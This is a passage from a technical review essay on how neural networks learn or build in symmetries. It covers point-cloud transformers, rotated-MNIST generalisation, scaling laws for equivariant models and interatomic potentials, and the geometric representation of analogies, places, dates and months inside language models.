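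The network handles shifts by constructing relative coordinates. In the first block, every point gives nearly all its attention to the same landmark point, and a shifted copy of the object often has the same landmark. A transformer block has a residual connection, which adds the result of the attention step to the block's input. Here the result points roughly opposite to the input, so adding it works like subtracting the landmark. For example, if three points on a line are at 2, 5 and 9, subtracting the first gives 0, 3 and 7. A shift of 10 moves the points to 12, 15 and 19, and subtracting the first again gives 0, 3 and 7. Small networks with residual connections learned to classify shifted objects accurately and consistently, while networks without them did not.

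Layer normalisation accounts for much of the invariance to scaling. This standard step subtracts the mean of a token's features and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) become the same list. The residual connection carries the original size past this step, which would spoil the invariance, but in the second block of the trained networks the attention results were much larger than the vectors on the residual connection, so the remaining size information had little effect.

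Residual connections therefore help the network with shifts but hinder it with scaling. This fits another of the researchers' explanations, that compositions are harder because the same parts of the network have to meet several requirements at once. Adding attention heads did not lead different heads to specialise in different symmetries.

The same ingredients appear in equivariant tasks. When the network had to predict the direction perpendicular to an object's surface at each point, its attention weights were again nearly invariant under rotation. Exact equivariance would require the matrix that produces the values to commute with every rotation. The learned matrix did so only approximately, and only on the inputs the network was likely to receive, namely the objects in the data and their rotated copies.

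The evidence for these mechanisms is mostly correlational. The researchers trained stripped-down networks to show that some of the mechanisms can work, but they did not intervene in the full networks to check whether the networks' answers depend on these mechanisms. The models were also very small.

### When a symmetry does not carry over

Every class in the point-cloud study came with transformed copies. Real experience is less even, as when a child sees a toy from all sides but a wardrobe only upright. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) asked whether a network can learn about rotation from some classes and apply what it learned to another.

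In one experiment, researchers rotated each MNIST digit to eight evenly spaced angles. The training set included all eight angles for nine of the ten classes, but left out the upright pictures for the remaining class, say the 5s. A network that had learned rotation in general should recognise an upright 5 after training on tilted 5s and on the other digits at every angle. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing pictures than on ordinary test pictures. Training for over a thousand passes through the data did not help. Using more closely spaced angles improved accuracy, but only gradually, without the sudden jump one might expect if a network had discovered the symmetry.

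Perin and Deny explain this by treating a very wide network as a kernel method, with fixed similarities between pictures. Take two digits, each at N angles, with the label +1 for one digit and −1 for the other. Arrange the 2N pictures in a ring so that the labels alternate, and hide one picture. If the similarity between two pictures depends only on how far apart they are on the ring, the table of similarities is a convolution on the ring, so it multiplies each Fourier wave by a number λ_k. The alternating labels are themselves the fastest wave, with multiplier λ_N, and the error on the hidden picture is

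error = (1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ_k over all waves).

Suppose there are two angles per digit. Each picture has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.2 to the other picture of the same digit and 0.5 to both pictures of the other digit. The multipliers are 2.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, which gives an error of about 2.5. The network predicts −1.5 where the answer is +1, because the hidden picture resembles the wrong digit more than it resembles its rotated copy. If the similarity between the digits falls to 0.1, the error is 0.95 and the prediction is 0.05, which has the correct sign.

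Such a network therefore succeeds when the classes are far apart, or when the rotation angles are so closely spaced that the held-out image has near neighbours with the right label. Both conditions depend on local similarity between images. An upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4, and the theory includes no mechanism by which the network could learn from other digits to connect the two 4s.

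Built-in invariance is a special case of the formula. A convolutional network that averages over all positions at the end gives every shifted copy of a digit the same similarities. Some of the multipliers are then zero, so the average of 1/λ_k is infinite and the error is zero. A network that instead flattens its last grid into a list loses this guarantee, and Perin and Deny found that such a network failed to carry shifts over to a partly seen class. Averaging over positions also gave low but nonzero errors for rotations, which the architecture does not cover. Perin and Deny suspect that this is because rotated copies share small local patterns.

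The formula is an approximation because real digits do not form an evenly spaced ring, but it tracked the errors of most of the networks tested. Its main limitation is the kernel assumption that features hardly change during training, since networks that fit this assumption also failed on the hierarchical grammars described earlier. The networks in the first experiment could learn features and still failed, but that experiment used a single small dataset, and Perin and Deny acknowledge that other networks or data could give a different result.

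### What separates success from failure?

The coverage of the training data accounts for part of the difference. Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer pre-trained on photographs and fine-tuned it on digits from every class, rotated to random angles. It misclassified 1.14 per cent of the test digits, half the error of Cohen and Welling's network, which had no pre-training. The best network with built-in rotation symmetry had an error of 0.68 per cent. A vision transformer can therefore become nearly invariant to rotation when every class appears at every angle, although a similar network failed when one class lacked one angle.

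Coverage in the training data cannot explain why the point-cloud transformer handled rotations and shifts beyond its training range. The form of the input probably matters. When a point cloud rotates, the same 3 × 3 matrix multiplies every token. This leaves the inner product between two tokens unchanged, and attention already computes inner products. When a picture rotates, pixels move between patches and the contents of each patch change, and no single step in a vision transformer computes a quantity that stays the same. On this reading, a network can extend a symmetry beyond its examples when its ordinary operations include a simple way to compute something invariant. Otherwise it must rely on resemblance to the training data, as the convolutional networks of 2018 did with unusual photographs.

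If this explanation is right, Perin and Deny's conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries is too broad, although it fits their own experiments well. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly. Santos-Escriche and colleagues did not limit transformed copies to some classes, and Perin and Deny did not train on coordinates.

### Letting training choose the symmetry

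A soft-equivariant network is designed to favour certain symmetries, but training can override them if the data do not fit. One way to build such a network is to add a penalty to the loss for departures from the symmetry. Another is to give the network both invariant and non-invariant information and penalise its use of the non-invariant kind.

*Symmetry Fingerprinting with Geometric Learnable Invariants Transformers* (Smets, Bellaard and Wils, 2026) takes the second approach. The model approximates each picture by 16 soft-edged blobs and gives each blob a token that stores its geometry and brightness separately. For any two blobs, the attention step can use five quantities. One describes how the second blob lies relative to the first, and stays the same when the whole picture is shifted, turned, scaled or sheared. The others are the first blob's absolute size, orientation, degree of stretching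 and location, each of which changes under some of these transformations.

The network adds random noise to each quantity, and training adjusts the amount. The loss penalizes low noise, so training keeps the orientation signal clean only if orientation helps to identify a digit. Otherwise, training raises the noise until the signal is useless, and the network becomes approximately invariant to rotation. The final noise levels then show which symmetries the network learned.

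Smets and colleagues trained the network on twelve versions of MNIST, one untransformed and eleven randomly transformed, each by a different group. In every case the noise rose to its maximum for exactly the quantities that the transformations had made unreliable. On the untransformed digits it stayed low for all five, so the network kept using orientation, which it needs to tell a 6 from a 9. Its accuracy was similar to that of a vision transformer of the same size.

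The designer still has to list the candidate symmetries in advance and supply suitable quantities for each, so training selects from that list and does not discover new symmetries. Smets and colleagues have tested the method only on MNIST, with a network of about 35,000 weights.

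## Does building in symmetry still pay when data and compute are plentiful?

An ordinary network can learn a symmetry from training examples that cover it well, so building the symmetry in might matter less as datasets grow. The best-known argument for expecting this is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. From seventy years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods work best in the long run because they can use ever more computation. In chess, Go and speech recognition, programs with built-in human knowledge did well at first, but search and learning on a larger scale later outperformed them. Applied to symmetry, the lesson suggests that an equivariant network performs better while data and compute are scarce, and that a plain network later overtakes it. Sutton did not reject every built-in assumption, however, and noted that computer vision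 kept convolution and certain kinds of invariance when it dropped hand-designed features.

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why the advantage of equivariance could persist at any scale rather than fade. Training gradually narrows down a space of candidate functions. A plain network starts with nearly all functions, while an equivariant one starts with only those that have the right symmetry, so all of its training can go into choosing among them. This argument does not depend on the amount of data.

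We can compare the two expectations using scaling laws, which are empirical rules for how a network's error falls as its training grows. If C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, the test loss often follows

L = F / C^γ.

On a log-log plot this is a straight line, where F sets the height and the scaling exponent γ sets the slope. If symmetry lowers F and leaves γ alone, the equivariant network leads by the same factor at every budget. If the plain network has the larger γ, it eventually overtakes the equivariant one, as one would expect from Sutton's argument. If the equivariant network has the larger γ, its lead keeps growing.

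### Colliding objects

Brehmer and colleagues ran their test on simulated collisions. Each scene contains three to ten rigid objects, with surfaces made of about 5,500 triangles in total. The network receives the scene at two successive moments and predicts the objects' positions at the next. The correct answer is equivariant under shifts, rotations and reflections, as long as the direction of gravity turns with the scene.

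One network was a standard transformer. The other was the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which stores positions, directions and rotations in blocks of 16 numbers and processes them only in ways that commute with movements in space. Both networks treat each triangle as a token, are permutation-equivariant, and move each object as a rigid whole. The standard transformer therefore also has a good deal of geometry built in, and the comparison concerns only the effect of building in equivariance to movements in space.

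With budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations and practically unlimited data, the best achievable losses were

L_plain = 1.03 / C^0.268 and L_equivariant = 0.14 / C^0.236.

The 95 per cent intervals for the two exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, overlap almost completely. The equivariant network's loss was about half the plain network's throughout the tested range. In the fits, the ratio of the plain network's loss to the equivariant network's falls from 2.3 to 1.8 over that range, and the lines cross near 10^27 operations if extended, but the intervals are far too wide to support such a forecast.

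With an exponent of 0.268, the plain network needs about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss (2^(1/0.268)). But the operation counts are nominal. They assume that the hardware is always busy, and the equivariant network's many small operations often left it idle. Brehmer and colleagues report that two networks with the same nominal count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. Without faster software, most of a thirteenfold advantage in nominal compute could therefore disappear when the equivariant network is trained.

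The two networks also differ in how they best use more compute. According to the fits, with ten times as much compute, the plain transformer should double in size and train on five times as much data, while the equivariant one should become nearly five times larger and train on only twice as much data. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that a few of the 16-number blocks are enough to describe free flight and gravity, whereas precise collisions need many more ordinary features.

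A second experiment fixed the budget at 10^18 operations and varied the number of distinct training examples over five orders of magnitude. The equivariant network's lead over the plain one was much larger when examples were few. Data augmentation closed this gap when training repeated the same examples thousands of times. When there was enough data for each example to appear only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network was still ahead. Augmentation could therefore make up for a shortage of data, but it did not reduce the compute needed.

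### Forces between atoms

A different pattern appeared in a study of interatomic potentials, functions that give the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Quantum-mechanical calculations of these values are accurate but slow, so chemists train networks on the results and use the networks instead. The energy is invariant under shifts and rotations, and the forces rotate with the atoms.

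In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of message-passing network for a single pass over 34 million molecules with an average of 27 atoms. One, EGNN, designed by Satorras and colleagues, combines distances with vectors along the lines between atoms. Another, GemNet-OC, uses invariant distances and angles. A third, eSEN, has features that include higher-order tensors. A feature of order l has 2l + 1 numbers, which a rotation mixes only with one another. Order 0 is a single invariant number, order 1 is a vector, and higher orders describe finer angular detail.

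| Network | Geometric information in the messages | Compute exponent | Data exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | Relative positions, without symmetry constraints | 0.142 | 0.31 | about 130 times as much |
| EGNN | Distances and vectors | 0.173 | 0.39 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.50 | 15 times |
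| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 0.75 | 6 times |

The slopes differ here, so the gap between the networks widens with compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time on identical hardware and found the same trend, so idle processors do not explain the widening gap. They conclude that developers should not rely on a network to discover symmetry, especially at large scale.

Substitutes for built-in symmetry did not change the slope. One was a symmetry loss, which penalised errors on randomly rotated copies of each molecule. With five copies per molecule, training took six times as much compute and the compute exponent stayed the same, so the plain network did worse for a given amount of compute. Augmentation with random rotations helped only when data was scarce. When the plain network trained on 1 per cent of the molecules for 100 passes, it eventually overfitted and stopped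 following its power law. Augmentation restored the exponent of 0.14, but eSEN kept its steeper slope on the same small dataset, and its lead continued to grow.

### Why do the two studies disagree?

Brehmer and colleagues measured squared errors, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's loss formula uses unsquared errors, so their exponents can't be compared directly. Squaring an error doubles its exponent, so the plain transformer's 0.268 corresponds to about 0.134, close to the plain message-passing network's 0.142. Halving the equivariant transformer's exponent gives 0.118, still well below the 0.173 to 0.403 of the equivariant molecular networks.

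The symmetry group cannot explain most of the spread in the table. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all obey rotational symmetry exactly, yet their exponents differ by more than a factor of two. GemNet-OC scales better than EGNN although it handles only invariant quantities, probably in part because its messages can depend on four atoms at once. Raising the highest tensor order in eSEN from 2 to 4 also improved the exponent without adding any symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's "degree of equivariance" seems closer to the amount of geometric detail a layer can express. Symmetry may still help indirectly, because tensor features come from equivariant design.

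The comparison between the plain network and EGNN is more relevant to symmetry, and there the compute exponent rises only from 0.142 to 0.173. Even this is more than the kernel theorems would suggest. Both networks already ignore a molecule's position, so for 27 atoms, ignoring its orientation too lowers the dimension only from 78 to 75. In those theorems, this raises the data exponent by at most 4 per cent, but the measured data exponent rose by about a quarter. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that no theory yet explains this effect.

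The choice of plain network, meaning one without built-in rotational symmetry, matters too. Brehmer and colleagues used a transformer in which every triangle can exchange information with every other. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found transformers unstable on their task and used a basic message-passing network instead. That network got worse as they added layers, whereas the equivariant networks kept improving until they had 12 to 16 layers. The message-passing network may therefore represent plain networks poorly.

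Finally, both studies are small by industrial standards. The molecular networks had to fit in a single graphics processor's 40 gigabytes of memory. The largest compute budget in the collision study was about a millionth of what the largest language models of 2024 used. Sutton's argument concerns the long run, and neither study is large enough to settle it.

A more recent comparison found the opposite order. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained three machine-learned interatomic potentials (MLIPs) on 10,000 to 1.16 million structures, most of them crystals and other materials. With randomly chosen training data, loss fell fastest as data increased for PET, a transformer that works within each atom's neighbourhood and has no built-in rotational symmetry. Its data exponent was 0.64, against 0.43 for MACE, which is equivariant, and 0.213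 for M3GNet, which uses invariant quantities. The fitted curves also give PET the lowest loss on the full training set, at about 0.015, compared with about 0.019 for MACE and 0.059 for M3GNet.

These exponents do not directly measure the value of a symmetry, because each one reflects the whole combination of network, training data and test. Keane and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant floor, and PET had the highest floor, which makes the rest of its curve look steeper. They tested one version of each network and did not match the networks' sizes. Changing how they selected training structures also changed the exponent by a factor of 1.6 to 2 within each architecture. With 10,000 structures chosen for chemical variety, MACE did worse than M3GNet, although people expect equivariant features to help most on small datasets.

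Lippmann and Hamprecht report another result contrary to the usual expectation. In some experiments with networks that rotate each atom's surroundings to a standard pose, built-in symmetry gave steeper improvement as data grew, while augmentation gave better accuracy when data were scarce. They advise against a general rule either to enforce equivariance or to drop it.

### What equivariant layers cost

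Combining higher-order tensors takes a lot of computation. To produce a result that rotates correctly, a layer multiplies the components of two tensors pair by pair and adds the products with fixed weights, called Clebsch–Gordan coefficients. If the tensors go up to order L, the computation required by the standard method grows as L^6. In 2023 Saro Passaro and Larry Zitnick reduced this to L^3 by first rotating the coordinates so that the line between two atoms lies along a fixed axis, which makes most of the coefficients zero. For L = 4, that is 64 times less computation, ignoring constant factors. The eSEN network uses this method, which is one reason Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could train it at scale.

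Plots of loss against operations don't show the extra work that equivariant networks create for researchers. Equivariant layers often need special code to run fast on graphics processors. Lippmann and Hamprecht add that there are fewer standard recipes for initialising and training these networks, and that the bottleneck is often the time researchers spend on development and debugging.

These computational demands can change quickly. In *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation*, Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues (2026) train equivariant potentials based on two existing designs, NequIP and Allegro, on very large datasets. They report leading inference speeds and a large reduction in the resources needed for training, which they attribute to software improvements.

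### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

The most prominent example of developers removing a symmetry comes from protein structure prediction. AlphaFold 2, described by Google DeepMind in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Its final part, the structure module, gives each amino acid a position and orientation. The module's attention step places points in each amino acid's coordinate frame and compares them only by the distances between them, so rotating the whole protein leaves the attention weights exactly the same.

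AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced this module with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. The model works on raw coordinates and is trained on randomly rotated and shifted examples. Lippmann and Hamprecht quote the developers as finding that the architecture did not require invariance or equivariance under these movements, and that they left out both to simplify the design. The developers had also noticed that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced accuracy only slightly.

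AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can work without exact rotational symmetry. It was more accurate on many tasks, but this does not show that dropping the symmetry helped, because the new system also handles DNA, drugs and other molecules, and much else changed besides the structure module.

Models that generate conformers, the three-dimensional shapes that a flexible molecule can take, also moved away from built-in rotational symmetry. Yuyang Wang and colleagues introduced one without it in their 2023 paper *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*. Santos-Escriche and colleagues list several later molecular models that also rely on data augmentation. Exact symmetry has limited value in these tasks because a generated protein or molecule can face any direction, and a network that is slightly better at some orientations than others can still produce good shapes.

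### The leading interatomic potentials

Interatomic potentials with and without built-in rotational symmetry are both competitive. eSEN and UMA, a family of models from Meta that builds on eSEN, have equivariant designs. Orb-v3, from Orbital Materials, doesn't build in rotational symmetry but encourages it with an extra loss term.

The strongest evidence for the unconstrained approach comes from *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, in which Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) enlarged PET to 730 million weights and tested it on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable materials. PET scored 0.924 for telling stable from unstable materials, against 0.925 for eSEN and 0.906 for an earlier NequIP model. Its error in predicting heat conduction was 0.119, against 0.125 for NequIP and 0.170 for eSEN. Bigi and colleagues averaged PET's predictions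 over a grid of rotations for these tests, but the averaging significantly affected only the geometry of the predicted structures.

On a collection of drug-like and other small molecules, a smaller PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven test groups and lower force errors in five. PET trained for three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total compute was similar. PET still has to use some of its training to learn the symmetry, but in this comparison its simpler layers seem to have made up for that.

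Like the other leading models, PET does have built-in symmetry under permutations and shifts. To explain why developers keep some symmetries and drop others, Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies a network would need to learn each one. They assume that the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (a typical chemical bond is one or two ångströms long).

- The orderings of 30 neighbouring atoms number 30!, or about 10^32.
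- Shifts of a repeating box 10 ångströms wide take (10/0.1)³, or a million, copies.
- Rotations of an atom's surroundings, out to 4 ångströms, take 4π·4²/0.1², or about 20,000.
- Reflection takes two.

The figure for rotations is too low because it counts only the directions in which a single atom can lie. A full rotation also includes a turn about that direction, which multiplies the count by about 250 and gives five million. By this measure, rotation is then no easier than shifts. Developers still have other reasons to drop built-in rotation symmetry. Large datasets contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations, which serve as data augmentation, and users can average out the remaining error afterwards. Developers gain nothing by giving up shift symmetry, because any network that uses relative positions provides it with almost no extra work.

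### When the constraint has to be exact

A molecular simulation uses a potential to compute the forces, moves the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats this perhaps millions of times, so errors too small to matter in a single prediction can add up. Conservation of energy is the clearest example. The force on each atom should be the negative gradient of one energy function, f = −∇V, which guarantees that atoms returning to their starting positions have gained no energy.

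Many recent networks can predict forces directly, without computing a gradient, which makes them two to three times faster. Forces predicted this way need not come from any energy function. Suppose a network adds an error of (−0.01y, 0.01x) to the force on a particle at (x, y). If the particle moves counterclockwise around a circle of radius 1, the error has size 0.01 and always points along the direction of travel, so the particle gains 2π × 0.01, or about 0.06, units of energy per lap and about six units after a hundred laps. This error is equivariant under rotations of the plane, so building in rotational symmetry does not prevent it.

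Data augmentation offers no simple way to teach a network that forces must come from an energy function. For that to hold, the derivative of force component i with respect to coordinate j must equal the derivative of component j with respect to coordinate i. For 30 atoms, this gives 4005 equations for every arrangement, and checking them during training takes too much computation. Bigi and colleagues found that networks that predict forces directly often did worse in applications than networks that compute forces from the gradient of an energy, even when the direct networks had equal or lower test errors. They recommend training with direct forces first, which takes less computation, and then with gradient forces. eSEN and UMA are also trained in two stages. A simulation can also combine the two, using the faster direct forces for most steps and regularly correcting them with gradient forces.

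Small violations of rotational symmetry are easier to repair. Randomly rotating the atoms together at every step before computing the forces, then rotating the forces back, adds almost no computation and makes the errors vary randomly instead of always having the same directional bias.

Exact symmetry can keep a model from finding a more stable structure. At low temperature, titanium is more stable in a hexagonal arrangement than in a body-centred cubic one. But in a perfect cubic crystal the forces on every atom cancel by symmetry, so an equivariant network leaves the atoms where they are, even though the arrangement is unstable. When Bigi and colleagues ran PET on this crystal, PET's slight asymmetries were enough to move the atoms towards a more stable arrangement. The shift is a nuisance for someone who wants to study the cubic crystal, and such changes can cause software that classifies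 structures by their symmetry to misclassify them. Across 256,963 materials, 70 per cent of the structures that PET relaxed with gradient forces kept their original symmetry at a tolerance of 0.01 ångström, and 88 per cent did at 0.1 ångström. Users who know the correct symmetry can also impose it during the calculation.

Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that a potential with exact symmetry and exact energy conservation can still give a wrong simulation. Training constrains the learned energy only near arrangements of atoms that the real material is likely to visit. With many atoms, the unlikely arrangements fill a vastly larger volume. If the learned energy is too low there, a long simulation can spend nearly all its time in these unlikely arrangements. In another construction, the simulation falls into a false energy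 well and takes exponentially long to leave it, even if it starts from a training example on which the network makes no error.

Under explicit assumptions, a learned potential can respect all the symmetries, depend only on each atom's neighbourhood and have a tiny error per atom, yet the simulated distribution can become almost entirely wrong as the number of atoms grows. Ananth and Yue deliberately constructed these worst cases, which do not imply that any existing model fails. The theorems that rule out such failures require the learned energy to be controlled everywhere, including far from the training data. In particular, it must never fall much below the true energy, and no symmetry guarantees that.

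## Which relations of meaning show up as geometry, and do networks use them?

No symmetry of a domain determines where the word "queen" should lie relative to "king" in representation space, so we have to look inside trained networks to see how they represent relations of meaning.

A relation is present in a network's activations if we can recover it from them. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a linear function fitted to predict some property, such as a city's latitude, from the activations. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the property, because the information may be a by-product that has no effect on the output. To test for use, researchers intervene by changing the activations while the network runs and checking whether the output changes as it would if the network used the property.

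### Word analogies

A word embedding gives each word a fixed vector, often of a few hundred numbers, learned from the words that appear near it in text. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that pairs of words related in the same way often differ by about the same vector. For example, king − man + woman lies close to the vector for queen, so the four vectors form an approximate parallelogram. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", the offset method picks the word whose vector has the smallest angle to king − man + woman.

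Mikolov and colleagues' vectors answered almost 40 per cent of a set of grammatical analogies correctly. Later results varied widely with the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a popular set of vectors, scored 75 per cent on analogy tests of this form but less than 30 per cent on BATS, a larger benchmark.

Scores of this kind also depend on which answers the test allows. Linzen (2016) observed in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* that the standard test never accepts the three words in the question as answers. Without this rule, the method usually returns one of them, most often the starting word, here king. *Sentence Analogies* (2020) also notes that the rule raises scores drastically.

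*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) traces the problem to the offsets themselves. Scale every word vector to length 1, and write o₁ for woman − man and o₂ for queen − king. A little algebra shows that queen beats king only if

o₁·o₂ > ½‖o₂‖².

If the two offsets are equally long, the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees for the correct answer to be nearer to the predicted point than the starting word is. This is a lenient requirement, since the angle in a perfect parallelogram would be zero, yet the starting word is usually nearer. Offsets that fail this test can still have something in common. In 300 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within ten degrees of perpendicular, so an angle of 70 degrees would be very unlikely by chance.

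Under the exclusion rule, a method can succeed without any consistent offset. If "cars" is the nearest neighbour of "car", returning that neighbour gives the right plural whatever the first pair was. Linzen therefore proposed comparing the offset method with baselines that ignore the offset. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found that the offset method and two better-performing alternatives all depend on how similar the words' vectors are. They argued against using analogies as a benchmark or as a model of how vectors encode linguistic relations.

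Some relations cannot form parallelograms. If the same offset leads from hot to cold and from cold to hot, it must be zero. If one offset leads from dog to animal and from cat to animal, dog and cat must be the same point. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared word vectors with people's ratings of how similar two relations are, and found that the parallelogram model captured some semantic relations better than others. In 2020 the same three researchers reported that simple similarity between words predicts the analogies people produce better than parallelograms do.

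*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) gives the parallelogram model some new support. People rated analogies completed by language models higher, on average, than those completed by other people, and the parallelogram model predicted the language models' answers better than the human ones. The parallelogram model's earlier failures may therefore be partly due to the analogies people happen to produce. But simple similarity predicted both sets of answers better than it did, and predicting an answer does not show that the language model computed it by adding an offset.

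### Offsets inside language models

Parallelograms are rough in language models too. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, examined early activations of Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, and found that groups such as Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern were usually far from forming parallelograms. One reason is that the direction in which activations varied most corresponded mainly to word length, and "Switzerland" is a long word. Once they projected out such distractors, the offsets for each relation clustered tightly. However, they chose the projection using labels for each pair's relation, so some of the clustering may come from the fitting.

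How often words occur together also matters. One of the studies that Lee and colleagues survey found linear representations for common pairings, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

For whole sentences, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) replaced the straight offset with a movement along the surface of a sphere (*Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*). They learned an average movement from pairs such as a sentence and its negation, then applied it to new sentences. Across seven languages and three embedding models, the predicted vectors for negation had a mean cosine similarity of 0.788 with the true ones. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because a sentence and its negation share most of their words and may already have similar vectors.

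The clearest evidence that a model uses an offset comes from a relation that has little to do with word meaning. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models short lists of facts, such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", followed by a question about one of them. He recorded how the activations changed when the question switched from the first fact to the second, and averaged the change over many lists. He then took a new list of four facts, with different names and foods, and added the average change to the activations for a question about the first fact.

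If the vector means "second fact", the model should now answer with the second food in the new list. Across all switches between the four facts, this worked in 84.1 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9 per cent for Gemma-3-4B and 36.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. The offset follows the order of the facts, not the order of the names. In lists where one fact had two subjects, choosing the vector by fact order gave the intended answer in 65.3 per cent of Qwen's cases, while choosing it by name order never did.

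### Places and dates

A continuous property such as latitude could lie along a single direction. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through the Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of each name. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. R² is the share of variation that the probe explains on new names, so 1 is perfect.

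The last two columns give the fraction of names that a probe places closer to a given name's true position than it places that name itself. Chance is 0.5. In the final column, the probe's training data left out the whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year that the given name belongs to.

| Names | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
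|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines (date) | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

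Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones, so the information is linearly readable. But a probe could also produce a good map from a model that represented only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn each country's latitude and longitude. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probes' training data. The error more than doubled but stayed well below chance, and the probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others, though not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model itself encodes position. Date predictions worsened much less when a whole century was left out.

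Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that linear probes can also recover spatial and temporal coordinates from word embeddings, which are simpler systems that learn only from how often pairs of words occur together. This confirms the pattern but makes it weaker evidence of a sophisticated model of the world.

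Gurnee and Tegmark also ran a small test of whether the network uses the coordinates. In the 7-billion-weight model, they fixed the activity of a single neuron that correlated with release dates at a range of values while the model completed a sentence about when a song, a film or a book was written. Changing this neuron alone could change the predicted decade in all three cases. This shows a causal effect, but only for one neuron and three titles. They conjecture that the coordinates belong to a broader world model that the network uses to make predictions.

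Failed probes can mislead too. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a network trained on the board game Othello, in which linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent. The network represented the board linearly, but the researchers had first tested for the wrong categories.

### Circles for days and months

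A straight line represents the months poorly because December is next to January as well as November. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns that need at least two dimensions. A circle counts because its two coordinates depend on each other. For example, if a point on a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin has horizontal coordinate 1, its vertical coordinate must be 0. A pair such as latitude and longitude does not count if the two vary independently, since they are then just two separate properties.

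The researchers searched with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Directions used to represent the same circle tend to be similar, so they grouped similar directions and examined each group. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. Most of the thousand groups in GPT-2 had no such clear interpretation.

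A model can have circles for weekdays and months and still be poor at calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues tested models with questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10. Karkada and colleagues also found circles for the months in word embeddings, which do no arithmetic.

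To test whether the two larger models use the circles, Engels and colleagues fitted a probe that places day d at the point (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)). They moved the activations for, say, Monday to the point for Thursday and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. They measured how much higher the model then scored the answer for Thursday than the answer for Monday. In early layers, this edit worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation vector at that token with one from a Thursday prompt.

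The plane that the autoencoder found without calendar labels also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for a plane fitted to the task. When the researchers tried other points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. The models therefore use this plane to determine the day.

### Adding months in base 10

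If the days of the week lie on a circle, a model could add three days by rotating three sevenths of the way round it. Small transformers trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock, do use circles like this. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large model, Llama-3.1-8B, does the same when answering questions such as "what month is six months after August?"

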